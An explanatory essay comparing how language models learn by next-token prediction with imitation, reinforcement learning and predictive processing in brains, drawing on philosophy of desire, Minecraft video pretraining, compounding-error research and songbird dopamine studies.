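# Imitation in language models and prediction in the brain: whether they are the same kind of learning, and how wanting relates to expecting

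## Learning by predicting, by reward and by copying

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to give probabilities for what comes next in a passage. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on LLMs. People wrote most of the training text, so a model that predicts it well can also produce writing much like theirs, and many researchers therefore describe the training as imitation. According to predictive processing, an influential theory in neuroscience, perception, action and thought all work by reducing the difference between what the brain predicts and what it observes. Whether brains and LLMs learn in the same way depends on what a learner does with its predictions, and in particular on whether expecting something can ever amount to wanting it.

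Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 2*, an essay on the risks of future AI, describes a simple scene that illustrates most of the distinctions needed here. A man called Ahmed stands in a queue. After a few minutes he gets an ice cream, and nobody objects to his standing there. Suppose a woman on a nearby bench watches this.

She can learn a prediction from it. The next time somebody joins that queue, she will expect them to come away with an ice cream a few minutes later. She will probably also have an idea of what Ahmed wanted. She can do both without liking ice cream or caring how things turn out for him.

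If she does like ice cream, she can use the same knowledge to get a reward, by standing in the queue, waiting and then eating the ice cream. Byrnes stresses that she must already like ice cream. Watching Ahmed teaches her what would happen if she queued, but that knowledge alone doesn't give her a reason to queue.

Or she can copy the action, joining the line because Ahmed did, perhaps without having noticed what the people at the front were getting. Byrnes attributes the urge to copy that most people feel in such cases to innate social drives, so on his account even this copying starts from her desire to fit in.

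### What the learner gets back

Machine learning has a name for each of these, and the clearest way to define them is by the feedback that the learner receives.

Self-supervised learning means learning by predicting one part of the data from another, so that the data supply the right answer. The woman guesses that the man now at the window will walk away with a cone, and a moment later she sees whether he does, so nobody has to mark her guess. A common measure of error, or loss, is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the learner gave to what then happened. If she gave the cone a probability of 0.7 and it appeared, her loss is about 0.36; if she gave it only 0.1, her loss is about 2.3. Training adjusts the learner to reduce the average loss. The Gureckis Lab's teaching notes on reinforcement learning classify this same procedure, as used to train LLMs, as "unsupervised" learning, because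 no explicit teacher takes part.

In reinforcement learning, the learner gets a score for what it did but isn't shown what it should have done. The woman leaves her bench, joins a queue, and ten minutes later either has an ice cream or has reached a desk that sells parking permits. The Gureckis Lab compares this feedback to a grade, which shows a pupil how well the work went but not how to answer the question. The learner gets scores only for actions it has tried, so it has to try some that turn out badly. The score also often arrives late, so it is unclear which of many earlier steps led to it. The learner tries to find a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, that maximizes its expected total reward.

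Prediction can help with that aim. Because of what the woman learned on the bench, she doesn't have to try every queue in the park, and many reinforcement learning systems use a learned model of their surroundings in the same way. But the model does not determine what the system pursues. Someone who knew as much about the queue but loathed ice cream would stay away.

Imitation learning means training a system to act as a demonstrator did in the same situation, with the demonstrated action as the feedback. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) defines the task as approximating an expert's policy from a record of the expert's behaviour, typically a list of pairs (*s*, *a*), each a situation and the action the expert took in it. The simplest method is behavioural cloning. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes it as treating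 the pairs as ordinary training examples and adjusting the policy π to reduce the discrepancy between its actions and the expert's. With the logarithmic loss from above, that means minimising the average of −ln π(*a* | *s*) over the recorded pairs. The method uses no reward. It assumes that the expert acted well, so if Ahmed had joined the wrong queue, a policy trained on his actions would learn to join it too.

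A learner can copy a demonstrator's actions or the goal behind them. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, treats these as the two main approaches to imitation learning. Behavioural cloning copies the actions. Inverse reinforcement learning uses the same demonstrations to infer a reward that would explain them, then looks for a policy that earns a lot of that reward. If Ahmed stands in line for ice cream, a behavioural clone of him stands in the same line, while a learner that has inferred his liking for ice cream might walk round the corner to a van with no line.

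The demonstrator's actions may be missing from the data, which is a more serious problem, at least for the comparison with brains. Burnwal and Mehta (2025), in *Learning from Observation*, survey methods for learning only from the states that the expert passed through, a common situation because expert actions are often hard to record. The woman on the bench, for example, sees where Ahmed's body is from one moment to the next, but not the signals that his nerves sent to his legs. Those signals would be of little use to her anyway, since she has to move her own legs. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* counts such state-only records as material for imitation, but the learner then has to fill in the missing actions.

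Some learners can also do the thing they predict. For them, the right answer to a prediction is a demonstrated action, so one procedure meets the definitions of both self-supervised and imitation learning. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), a theoretical paper on imitation learning, makes this point about language models, stating that the standard way of training them to predict text is equivalent to behavioural cloning with the logarithmic loss.

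### How developers train a language model

An LLM takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose the training text contains the sentence "Ahmed queued for a few minutes and bought an ice cream". Given the text up to and including "ice", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and training then raises the probability of "cream" because that token came next. Pre-training, the first and largest stage, repeats this over a vast amount of existing text. Post-training then changes how the model responds. It often begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model still learns to predict the next token, but from a smaller set of examples that developers have chosen for the behaviour they show. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model writes answers, each answer is scored using people's preferences or an automatic check of the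 result, and training makes similar answers more or less likely depending on the score.

In *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) class both pre-training and supervised fine-tuning as imitation learning, where the situation is the sequence of tokens so far and the action is the next token. They add that this imitation sets the starting conditions for later reinforcement learning. A current chatbot has therefore learned from two sorts of feedback, first from right answers that were also demonstrated actions, and then from scores.

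### Belief, desire and direction of fit

When discussing rewards, it is easy to speak loosely of what a learner "wants". Philosophers have tried to be stricter. They call states such as believing that it will rain or hoping that it will not "propositional attitudes". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* gives the usual division into belief-like attitudes, such as believing, suspecting and expecting, and desire-like attitudes, such as desiring, wishing and hoping. On this classification, expecting an ice cream and wanting one are different kinds of attitude, so anyone who holds that wanting is a form of expecting has to explain why the division is misleading.

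Belief and desire are usually distinguished by direction of fit. The standard illustration comes from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), in which a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he puts in his basket. The two lists may end up identical, but a mismatch with the basket is corrected differently in each case. As Michael Thompson explains in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998), the detective changes his list, whereas the shopper changes what is in the basket. Belief is like the detective's list because it ought to change to match the world. A person with a desire is like the shopper and tries to change the world to match it.

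Anscombe also distinguished two things a person can mean by a sentence about her own future. "I am going to join that queue" normally expresses an intention, and the right kind of answer to "Why?" is a purpose, such as getting an ice cream. "I am going to sneeze" is only a prediction, so the speaker can answer "Why?" only with a cause or her evidence. Both sentences have the same grammar and both may come true, which partly explains how expecting to do something and intending to do it could look like a single state.

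Michael Smith, a philosopher who defends the distinction, tried to replace the metaphor of fit with a description of what beliefs and desires do. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, quote his proposal to attack it. He proposes that when a person has a perception that *p* is false, a belief that *p* tends to disappear, while a desire that *p* tends to remain and disposes the person to bring *p* about. If the woman in the queue sees the shutter close, she stops believing that the kiosk is open, but she still wants it to be open and may knock to get it reopened.

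Sobel and Copp give counterexamples for both belief and desire. An experienced driver on a hot day sees what looks like a puddle ahead but has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry. Sue, a fair-weather fan, truly wants a football team to win but stops wanting it once the team starts losing. Counting only perceptions that the person accepts as accurate would handle the driver's case, but it would make the definition of belief circular, because accepting a perception as accurate is already believing something. Sobel and Copp argue that every version of the account is either circular, because the contrary state is a belief, or gives wrong results, because that state is something weaker.

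This seems to be a good objection to using direction of fit to define belief and desire. It is a much weaker objection to using direction of fit to sort clear cases, and Sobel and Copp themselves agree that belief and desire are subject to different standards of rationality. The objection also means that nobody can refute the idea that desire is a special sort of prediction just by appealing to a definition. A prediction that persisted despite the evidence, and moved the body until it came true, would behave much as Smith says a desire does.

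Whether such a prediction is really a desire depends partly on what else desire involves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of Nora, who wants tea. She tends to make some, but she also finds the thought of it pleasant, keeps returning to it and judges it a good idea. On the most widely held theory, only the tendency to act is essential, so to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. Dennis Stampe objects with the example of a nervous tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will produce a double fault and who may, because of that belief, become disposed to serve that way. She expects the fault and her expectation helps to cause it, but she does not want it. Timothy Schroeder instead holds that to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning, which would tie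 desire directly to the kind of learning that works from scores.

We can apply these terms to brains without assuming that brains contain sentences. In *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, Yon, Heyes and Press (2020) call a state "belief-like" if it tracks what is probable and "desire-like" if it tracks what is valuable to the agent. They allow that both kinds of state may be unconscious patterns of activity in sensory or reward systems.

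### The two questions

Byrnes argues that an LLM turns observation into action in a way that no brain does. A separate question is whether wanting can be reduced to expecting. Some proponents of predictive processing think it can. On their view, a hungry rat presses a lever because it expects not to be hungry and therefore expects itself to press. Yon and colleagues think this reduction leaves too much behaviour unexplained.

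Whether imitation in language models and prediction in the brain are the same kind of learning depends partly on how wanting relates to expecting. When a pre-trained LLM gives a token a high probability, the token is likely to appear in its output, and no separate want is needed. If expecting an act could by itself produce the act in a person, brains and LLMs would be more alike than they look. They would still differ in one respect, because the woman on her bench learned to expect Ahmed's movements and would have to turn that into an expectation about her own.

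## How next-token training turns observed text into behaviour

Suppose a training document contains the sentence "The cat sat on the mat", and a model has received everything before "mat". A real vocabulary is large, but this example uses only three tokens. The model gives "mat" a probability of 0.5, "floor" 0.3 and "moon" 0.2. The document continues with "mat", so the loss is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69.

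The network's last layer produces one number for each token, called its logit, and the softmax function turns the logits *z* into these probabilities: *p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ). To work out which way to move each logit, the training program calculates the gradient of the loss, which is the rate at which the loss would change as that logit rose. For this loss the gradient is *p* − *y*, where *p* is the list of probabilities and *y* is a "one-hot" vector, with a 1 for the token that came next in the document and a 0 for every other token.

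In the example, the gradient is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) − (1, 0, 0) = (−0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The program moves each logit against its gradient. With a step of size 1, the logit of "mat" rises by 0.5, while those of "floor" and "moon" fall by 0.3 and 0.2. The new probabilities are about 0.68, 0.18 and 0.14, and the loss on the same sentence falls to about 0.38. If the document had continued with "moon", both the initial loss, at 1.61, and the correction would have been larger.

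| Next token | Probability before | After one step on "mat" | After one step on "moon" |
|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.31 |
| floor | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| moon | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.46 |

In a real network, the program can't set the logits directly, because they depend on the context and on the network's weights, its adjustable numbers (often billions of them). The program uses the chain rule to calculate how a change in each weight would affect the loss, then changes each weight very slightly. The same weights produce the predictions for every other context, so an update on this sentence may also make "mat" slightly more likely after "The dog lay on the". Without this effect on other contexts, a model could only repeat continuations it had seen in training.

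The calculation includes no reward, and "mat" is the right answer because the writer wrote it, even if the cat was really on the floor. Training also doesn't push the model towards always producing the most common word. If writers finish this sentence with "mat" 50% of the time, "floor" 30% and "moon" 20%, the average of *y* over many such sentences equals the original *p*, so the average gradient is zero and the probabilities stay the same on average. A learner rewarded only for "mat" would instead keep raising the probability of "mat".

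### From a probability to a word

To generate text, a separate program draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities. Before the training step, it would have drawn "mat" in about 50 of every 100 attempts. Afterwards, it draws "mat" in about 68. Training on a sentence written by someone else has thus made the model more likely to produce that word. The program adds the chosen token to the context, runs the network again, and repeats this until the answer is complete.

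An LLM's probabilities for the next word become text only because a developer has added a sampler, which uses them to pick a word. The same network can also measure how probable an existing document is, without producing any new text. Anyone who thinks that a brain acts by predicting has to find something in the brain that turns predictions into actions, as the sampler does for an LLM.

The training step on "mat" was behavioural cloning, with "mat" as the demonstrated action. Cloning is simple here because a document records its writer's actions as text, which is also what the model produces. The document doesn't record how the writer moved her fingers, but the model doesn't need that information to output the token "mat".

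### Learning to act from video

A video of somebody playing a computer game is less convenient than text because it doesn't show which keys the player pressed, and a model must press keys to play. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI tackled this problem in *Video PreTraining (VPT)* using Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make tools from them. They found about 270,000 hours of online video and kept about 70,000 hours of clean footage, none of which came with a record of the players' actions.

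They therefore paid contractors to play while a program logged every key press and mouse movement. They used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train an inverse model, a learned mapping from a perceived result to the action that would produce it. The model predicted the action at each moment of play from the frames before and after. It got 90.6% of key presses right and accounted for 97% of the variation in mouse movement on recordings held back from training. They then used it to label the 70,000 hours of online video and trained a second model on the labelled footage by ordinary behavioural cloning. The loss was the same as for "mat", except that the "observed" action was inferred by the inverse model.

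The cloned model learned to chop down trees, cut the logs into planks and build crafting tables, which players need to make most other items. It built an average of 0.19 tables per hour of play, compared with the contractors' 5.44. After further cloning on recordings of contractors building houses, it built 213 times as many tables and could also make stone tools. The best-known result also needed reinforcement learning. After cloning on early-game footage and then training on rewards for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe, the model made the pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute episodes. Human players with the same goal made it in 12%. Reinforcement learning from a randomly initialised network earned almost no reward.

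Labelling helps only if the inverse model needs fewer recordings than cloning does. Baker and colleagues found that it needed about a hundredth as many, and that 100 hours would probably have been enough. Morin, Byeon and colleagues (2026), in *On the Sample Efficiency of Inverse Dynamics Models for Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning*, explain that the true inverse model is usually a simpler function than the expert's policy and is often less random. Suppose a player reaches a fork in a tunnel. If later frames show the view swinging left, an inverse model only needs to have learned how the mouse turns the view. A policy has only the earlier frames, so it must capture how often players go left at such forks, which may depend on what they were looking for. Both advantages depend on the environment, and Morin and colleagues do not claim that inverse models always do better.

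They also set out the mathematics of a closely related method, which shows more exactly what is special about text. Let *v*(*s*′ | *s*) be a model that predicts the next situation *s*′, such as the next frame of a video, and let *h*(*a* | *s*, *s*′) be an inverse model. Together they make a policy. It first draws a next situation from *v* and then uses *h* to draw an action that would lead there:

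π(*a* | *s*) = ∫ *h*(*a* | *s*, *s*′) *v*(*s*′ | *s*) d*s*′

With unlimited unlabelled video and flexible enough models, this policy is the same as the one a learner would get by cloning the labelled video.

In text, the next situation is the old text with one more token on the end, and that token is the action. The inverse model therefore gives that token a probability of 1 and every other token 0, and the formula reduces to π = *v*. For an LLM, predicting what comes next and choosing what to do are the same calculation, whereas a model that predicted every frame of Minecraft perfectly would still need a way to work out which key to press.

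Robotics researchers have since used the same division of labour. In *DreamGen*, Jang, Ye and colleagues (2025) gave a video model a first frame and a written instruction, and it generated a video of a humanoid robot carrying out the instruction. An inverse model inferred the robot's actions from the video, and a policy then learned from the video and the inferred actions. The training data that people had provided by operating the robot remotely covered only picking things up and putting them down. On 14 new behaviours, such as pouring water and ironing a shirt, the average score rose from 11.2% to 43.2%. On 13 tasks in new surroundings, it rose from 0% to 28.5%. Some tasks gave partial credit, so these scores are not strictly success rates.

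In *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On*, Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026) start from first-person videos of people doing a task. Their system, RoboTryOn, replaces the human arms with the robot's and keeps the motion, objects and background. An inverse model then supplies the commands for the robot's joints. They had 50 human videos for each of eleven tasks, but remotely operated demonstrations for only four simple ones. Averaged over two robots, success on the other seven tasks rose from 2.1% to 60.0%. Two older methods, which use a geometric rule to convert human hand poses into robot actions, reached no more than 8.2% on either robot. Such a rule falls short partly because the shape of a hand doesn't show how firmly the robot has to grip.

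All these inverse models learned from some recordings that included the actions, made with the same controls the learner would use. The woman on the bench faces the same gap when she copies Ahmed, but an LLM doesn't, at least while it is producing text.

### When the model's own output becomes its input

During pre-training, the context always comes from a document. If the document says "The cat sat on the mat" and the model would have put "moon" instead of "mat", the program still feeds it "mat" before the next prediction. When the model generates text, its own output becomes part of the context. If the sampler draws "moon", the model has to continue from "The cat sat on the moon", a kind of text that was less common in its training data and that it will probably continue less well.

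Researchers had studied this problem in imitation learning long before chatbots. As Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, point out, standard supervised learning assumes that a model will face the same sort of data in use as in training, whereas a policy's own actions affect what it faces next. They showed that errors can compound as a result, with a bound on the learner's shortfall that grows with the square of the length of the task. Lecture slides from the University of Washington give a simplified version, which in terms of costs is

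*J*(learner) ≤ *J*(expert) + *T*²ε

where *J* is the total cost of a run, *T* is the number of steps and ε is the learner's error rate in the situations that the expert gets into.

The square comes from the worst case, in which the learner never recovers from a single mistake. If ε is 0.001 and mistakes have no consequences, a learner makes 0.1 mistakes on average in 100 steps and 0.2 in 200. If the first mistake ruins every later step, the average is nearly 5 bad steps in 100 and nearly 19 in 200, so doubling the length of the task almost quadruples the number of bad steps. In real tasks, recovery is often possible. A driver who drifts slightly out of lane can steer back, provided the training data contain some examples of steering back.

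The square also depends partly on how one measures the learner's error. The classic analysis of cloning counts the steps at which learner and expert disagree. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* analyses the logarithmic loss instead. A passage's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the losses on the individual tokens add up to −ln of the passage's probability. A model trained on this loss is therefore also learning which whole passages are likely. The paper proves that if the total reward for a task has a fixed maximum, the number of demonstrations a cloning learner needs does not have to grow with the task's length. If reward instead accumulates at every step and the expert is deterministic, the number grows linearly.

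These guarantees are better than the old one, but they require that the learner can represent the expert's policy and uses the same parameters at every step. An LLM meets the second condition, since one set of weights produces every token. The linear result also assumes an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, and human writers don't. The same paper shows that for experts who vary, quadratic growth can be unavoidable when reward accumulates at every step, unless mistakes are easy enough to recover from. In small experiments with generated text, the imitator's performance was largely independent of length, although this was less clear than in walking and video-game tasks.

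If a model gets each step right with a constant probability *p* and never corrects itself, its chance of completing *t* steps without error is *p*ᵗ. At 99% per step, that chance falls below one half after about 69 steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested this in LLMs with a simple task. Each model was given a list of common words, each paired with a number. On every turn it was then given one of the words and had to add that word's number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But even for Qwen3-32B, the best of them when answering without written reasoning, the chance of an error-free run fell below one half within 15 turns.

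The models' accuracy per turn fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues varied the share of wrong answers in the record of the model's earlier turns while keeping the record's length the same. Even with no wrong answers in the record, accuracy was somewhat lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further with every increase in the share of wrong answers. This effect persisted in larger models but was largely absent in models that write out reasoning before they answer, a skill developers usually train with reinforcement learning. One of these, GPT-5, could carry out over 2,100 steps in a single turn. Compounding error is therefore a real problem for LLMs, but it does not put a fixed limit on how long a task they can do.

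Sinha and colleagues suggest that next-token training itself causes the effect. In human text, a page full of arithmetic mistakes is good evidence that the next sum will also be wrong, so a model that continues the page with another mistake is predicting the text well even though it gets the sum wrong.

### Taking one's own acts as evidence

Ordinary compounding error would disappear if the model predicted the expert perfectly. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) describe a fault that would remain even then in *Shaking the foundations*. In their example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from recordings of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the recordings don't include what the expert knew beforehand.

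The model predicts the expert's recordings correctly. It gives each box a 0.5 probability of being opened, and once the expert has opened one, it predicts a prize with certainty. If the model chooses instead and the sampler draws box 1, "opened box 1" becomes part of the context. Every recording that contains those words has a prize in box 1, so the model again predicts a prize with certainty. The correct probability is now 0.5, because the box was chosen at random.

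The mistake is to treat the model's own choice as evidence of what the expert knew. Ortega and colleagues use the standard notation for interventions, do(*a*), to mean that something outside the recorded process set the action to *a*. In the example, P(prize | *a*) = 1 but P(prize | do(*a*)) = 0.5. A learner that handles this correctly treats the results of its action as evidence, but not the fact that it took the action.

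Their second example has five slot machines, and repeated play makes the error worse. The best machine pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with 0.25. The expert plays the best machine with probability 0.6 and each of the others with 0.1. Suppose the model plays machine 3 and wins nothing. That result divides the odds that machine 3 is the best by three. But if the model treats its own choice as the expert's, the choice multiplies those odds by six. The probability that machine 3 is the best then rises from 0.20 to 0.33 after a failure, when it should have fallen to about 0.08. In one of the runs that Ortega and colleagues print, machine 1 was the best, but a model that made this error played machine 3 in nineteen rounds out of twenty and won five times.

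A language model can get into this position if someone asks it what a café is serving today and the menu isn't in its context. People who write "Cheeseburgers are on the menu" have usually seen the menu. The model hasn't, but once it has generated that sentence, a pure predictor will continue the text as someone who had seen the menu would. Pasting the menu into the context largely solves the problem, and Ortega and colleagues agree that the error is small whenever the context reveals most of what the expert knew.

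More text of the same kind doesn't remove the error, because the text never contained the missing knowledge. It would help for an expert to say, after the model has made its own choice, what he would have done next. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) recommends doing this after training on existing recordings. The model first learns the rules of a game or the grammar of a language from the recordings, which takes a lot of data, and a shorter period of training through interaction then removes the error. Developers can do something similar when they post-train chatbots.

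Trained models still seem to be influenced by what appears in their own reasoning. In an experiment in *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers interrupted a model's reasoning about its next move on a grid, added a sentence claiming to have double-checked and found that the model's second choice was correct, and made the model act at once. When the model had given its original choice a probability below 0.7, it switched to the suggested action every time. When that probability was 0.95 or more, it still switched in 62.5% of cases. A comparison with similar sentences that named no action indicated that the content of the added sentence was mainly responsible. Taking such a claim seriously isn't foolish, since a real double-check would be good evidence, but the model gave it a great deal of weight when no check had taken place.

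Brains seem to have a partial safeguard against this confusion. Ortega and colleagues point out that the motor system sends the sensory system a copy of its commands, so that the brain does not mistake the effects of its own movements for outside events. That may be why people can't tickle themselves.

### "Just a next-token predictor"

Critics of LLMs often say that they are "just" next-token predictors. In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) quote and disagree with the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, who calls next-token prediction "an engineering fact" about what an LLM does. The term correctly describes the pre-training objective and the form of the output, but it describes very little of the computation that produces the output.

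The loss depends only on the probability that the model gave to the observed token, so any two computations that give the same probabilities get the same loss. A model could predict "43" after "17 + 26 =" by memorising the answer or by learning a procedure for adding, and it would score equally well either way. The difference would only show up on sums that weren't in the training data, which only the procedure would get right. Training on a large variety of text pushes a model to find general procedures, but calling it a "predictor" doesn't specify which ones it has found.

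Grzankowski and colleagues make a similar point by imagining one model trained to answer questions about baseball and another trained to give baking advice. Both predict tokens, so that fact can't explain why only one of them can tell you how to whisk an egg. The explanation has to come from what each model has learned about how words go together. Grzankowski and colleagues also argue that a thing's function can change. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its makers started to develop it as one. Similarly, a model that developers have trained to give helpful answers is no longer only a predictor. This second argument applies only to models that have had post-training, while the first also applies to models that have only been pre-trained.

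*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) provides some direct evidence about the computation. Researchers edited a transcript so that a Claude model appeared to have answered with an out-of-place word, then asked the model whether it had meant to use that word. By default, it answered that the word was an accident. When the researchers repeated the test and also added an internal representation of the word to the model's activity at an earlier point in the text, it answered that the word was intentional.

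The visible words before the question were the same in both cases. Internal activity from earlier in the transcript changed the answer, so the model was doing more than judging whether the word suited the conversation. The next-token loss doesn't require a model to check its earlier internal activity. But developers had already trained these models to detect and avoid out-of-character answers, so the experiment can't show that pre-training alone would have produced the ability. It also used an artificial intervention, and a model that relies on its earlier states for one purpose may have no general access to them.

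Even if we reject the description "just a predictor", a model that writes like a person need not work like one. *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, an essay on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues this with the example of an actress who learns to predict every drunk in a bar as an individual. She wouldn't get drunk by doing this, and getting drunk would make her predictions worse, because she would start to confuse one drinker with another. She would still be sober if someone then asked her to act out her prediction of a particular drinker. The essay concedes that people sometimes predict an angry friend by becoming a little angry themselves, but attributes this to their shared brain structure, which an LLM lacks when its training begins. This argument from analogy can't settle what any particular network does inside, but it identifies a shortcut that people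 can use when they imitate each other, and that an LLM would have to do without or learn from scratch.

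## How people and animals imitate, and whether the mechanism differs

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, argues that no person or animal imitates in the way that a pre-trained LLM does. His argument, from the June 2025 essay *Foom & Doom 2*, goes roughly like this:

1. When a person watches or listens to somebody else, her brain predicts the sights and sounds that will come next.
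2. When she acts, her brain sends motor commands to her own arms, mouth and other muscles.
3. There is no straightforward way to turn a predicted sight or sound into a motor command.
4. People often imitate each other anyway, so something else must make them do it. They imitate because they want to.
5. The want may be conscious or unconscious, but it always comes ultimately from reward signals in the brain.

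An LLM needs none of this, because training on "mat" directly makes it more likely to output "mat". Byrnes calls this the "magical transmutation" of observations into behaviour. He repeated the argument in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence) in 2026. He writes that predicting what someone else will say involves incoming sounds, whereas speaking involves sending commands to the larynx. He also makes the stronger claim there that "true" imitative learning is impossible in humans and animals.

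Byrnes argues that wanting plays a role in imitation because people don't copy everything they see. Seeing water run over a cliff, for example, doesn't make anyone want to jump off. You become more likely to try skateboarding if someone you admire takes it up, and less likely if someone you despise does.

This shows that human imitation is selective, but an LLM's imitation is selective too. Given a story about a boy who can't stand the skateboarders at his school, a pre-trained model will probably continue it with the boy keeping away from skateboards, even though the model gets no reward for choosing well. So selectivity alone doesn't show that rewards cause it, and Byrnes needs separate evidence about where people's selectivity comes from.

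The argument combines two claims: that a brain needs some translation between what it perceives and what it does, and that reward must drive the imitation. The first could be true without the second. OpenAI's Minecraft model needed a translation from video to key presses, but it learned to chop down trees without any reward. A brain might do something similar, but this would need to be tested with experiments.

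### Sutton on infants and squirrels

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, claims that "there's no basic animal learning process called imitation". He said this in Dwarkesh Patel's *Richard Sutton*, a podcast interview from September 2025, after Patel suggested that children begin by imitating the people around them. Sutton does accept prediction and trial and error as basic processes. In his view, infants in their first six months wave their hands and move their eyes around without being shown how. An infant may want to make the same sounds as its mother, he said, but it has no examples of the actions that would produce them.

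Sutton and Byrnes agree on that last point, that a translation is necessary. Sutton went further and denied that animals learn from examples of correct behaviour at all, pointing out that squirrels learn all about the world without going to school.

Patel replied with an argument from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Hunting seals in the Arctic takes a long series of steps, from making the bait to preparing the meat so that it doesn't poison anyone, and no individual could work them all out, so young hunters have to copy their elders. Sutton accepted this, but called imitation a small addition to trial and error and prediction. They therefore disagree partly about what needs explaining. Imitation may be a large part of how humans came to live in the Arctic even if it matters little to what they have in common with squirrels.

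A commenter on *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* objected that Sutton's denial of imitation only makes sense to someone who already interprets everything through his theory. This seems a fair criticism of how Sutton uses the word "imitation", but it doesn't answer his point about infants, who lack examples of the muscle movements behind a sound.

Patel later tried to narrow the gap in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* by describing imitation learning as reinforcement learning with a very short horizon, in which the model guesses a single token and is rewarded according to how well it predicted the true one. The comparison is partly right. Suppose a model gives "mat" a probability of 0.5, draws a token at random, and gets a reward of 1 if it draws "mat" and 0 if it doesn't. On average, a standard reinforcement learning update then pushes the logits in the same direction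 as the next-token loss does, but half as far, because half the draws get no reward. If the probability of "mat" were one in a hundred thousand, the average push would be a hundred thousand times smaller than the push from the next-token loss, which uses the correct token without the model having to draw it first.

The two methods also produce different results when writers vary, since only the next-token loss preserves the mixture. Patel thinks human learning resembles both kinds of machine learning without quite matching either. He doesn't claim that people learn culture by predicting tokens or by collecting a well-defined score.

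### How babbling could supply the translation

An infant can't tell from the sound "ba" which muscles its mother used. But every time it babbles, its brain sends a motor command and then receives the resulting sound. From enough of these pairs, it could learn an inverse model, which takes a sound and gives a command that would produce it. The next time its mother says "ba", the infant can use the same model on her voice.

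Suppose, to simplify, that tightening the vocal folds to level 2 gives a pitch of 300 hertz and level 3 gives 400. An infant that has babbled at both levels and then hears a sound at 350 hertz can guess that level 2.5 would match it, without having tried that level. This calculation uses no reward. Babbling gives the infant its own records of commands and the sounds they produced, with the commands serving as the right answers, whereas OpenAI had to pay contractors for records of this kind.

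The method depends on the infant hearing its own voice in the same format as everybody else's. Even then, an adult's voice is deeper, so the infant has to treat a low "ba" and a high "ba" as the same sound. Several mouth positions can also produce nearly the same sound, and an inverse model that averaged the commands for two of them might produce a different one. One way to avoid this is to learn to predict the sound from the command, then search for a command with the right predicted sound. An infant that has never made anything like a rolled "r" has no similar examples to learn from, so it will need more practice.

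Hand movements are harder to imitate, because an infant sees its own hands from a different angle than other people's. Facial expressions are harder still, because without a mirror an infant never sees its own face, so moving its eyebrows at random would teach it nothing about what raised eyebrows look like.

Byrnes's 2026 claim that imitative learning is impossible seems too strong. He is right that the brain has no built-in link between hearing a word and saying it. But once a child has learned that link by babbling, hearing a word could trigger the command for saying it, without a separate desire to copy anyone.

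Reward might still motivate the infant to babble. Young and adult zebra finches sing many practice songs when alone, and Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2021) found in *Intrinsic motivation for singing in songbirds is enhanced by temporary singing suppression* that dopamine regulates their motivation to do so. Dopamine is a chemical messenger well known for its role in learning from reward.

### What dopamine does while a finch practises

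Songbirds are the best-studied case of an animal learning to copy a sound. Among zebra finches, only males sing. Duke Today's *A Hit of Dopamine Tells Baby Birds* (2025) describes how a young male listens closely to his father's song and memorises it, then begins to babble and gradually works out how to produce notes that match it. He becomes proficient about three months after hatching.

Trial and error requires variation between attempts. Ölveczky, Andalman and Fee (2005), in *Vocal Experimentation in the Juvenile Songbird Requires a Basal Ganglia Circuit*, found a brain region that helps produce it. When they switched this region off with a drug, the young birds' songs rapidly but reversibly became much less variable.

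It also requires a score, and the finch gets no food for singing a good note. *Correctness is its own reward*, a paper on how such learning could work, proposes that the bird must build an internal reward function by comparing what it hears with what it is aiming for. The father's song would then be the standard for judging each attempt, but the bird would still have to discover the right muscle commands itself.

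Gadagkar, Puzerey and colleagues, in *Dopamine neurons encode performance error in singing birds* (2016), looked for signs of this score in the brain. They recorded from 125 neurons in 26 birds, in a part of the midbrain that contains many dopamine neurons. A computer played a 50-millisecond sound over one chosen syllable of each bird's song about 44% of the time, so that the bird seemed to hear itself get the syllable wrong. In 17 of the neurons, firing fell by an average of 75% after a distorted syllable and rose by an average of 77% after an undistorted one. The team confirmed that 14 of the 125 neurons sent signals to Area X, a region that the bird needs for learning song, and 13 of those 14 showed this pattern.

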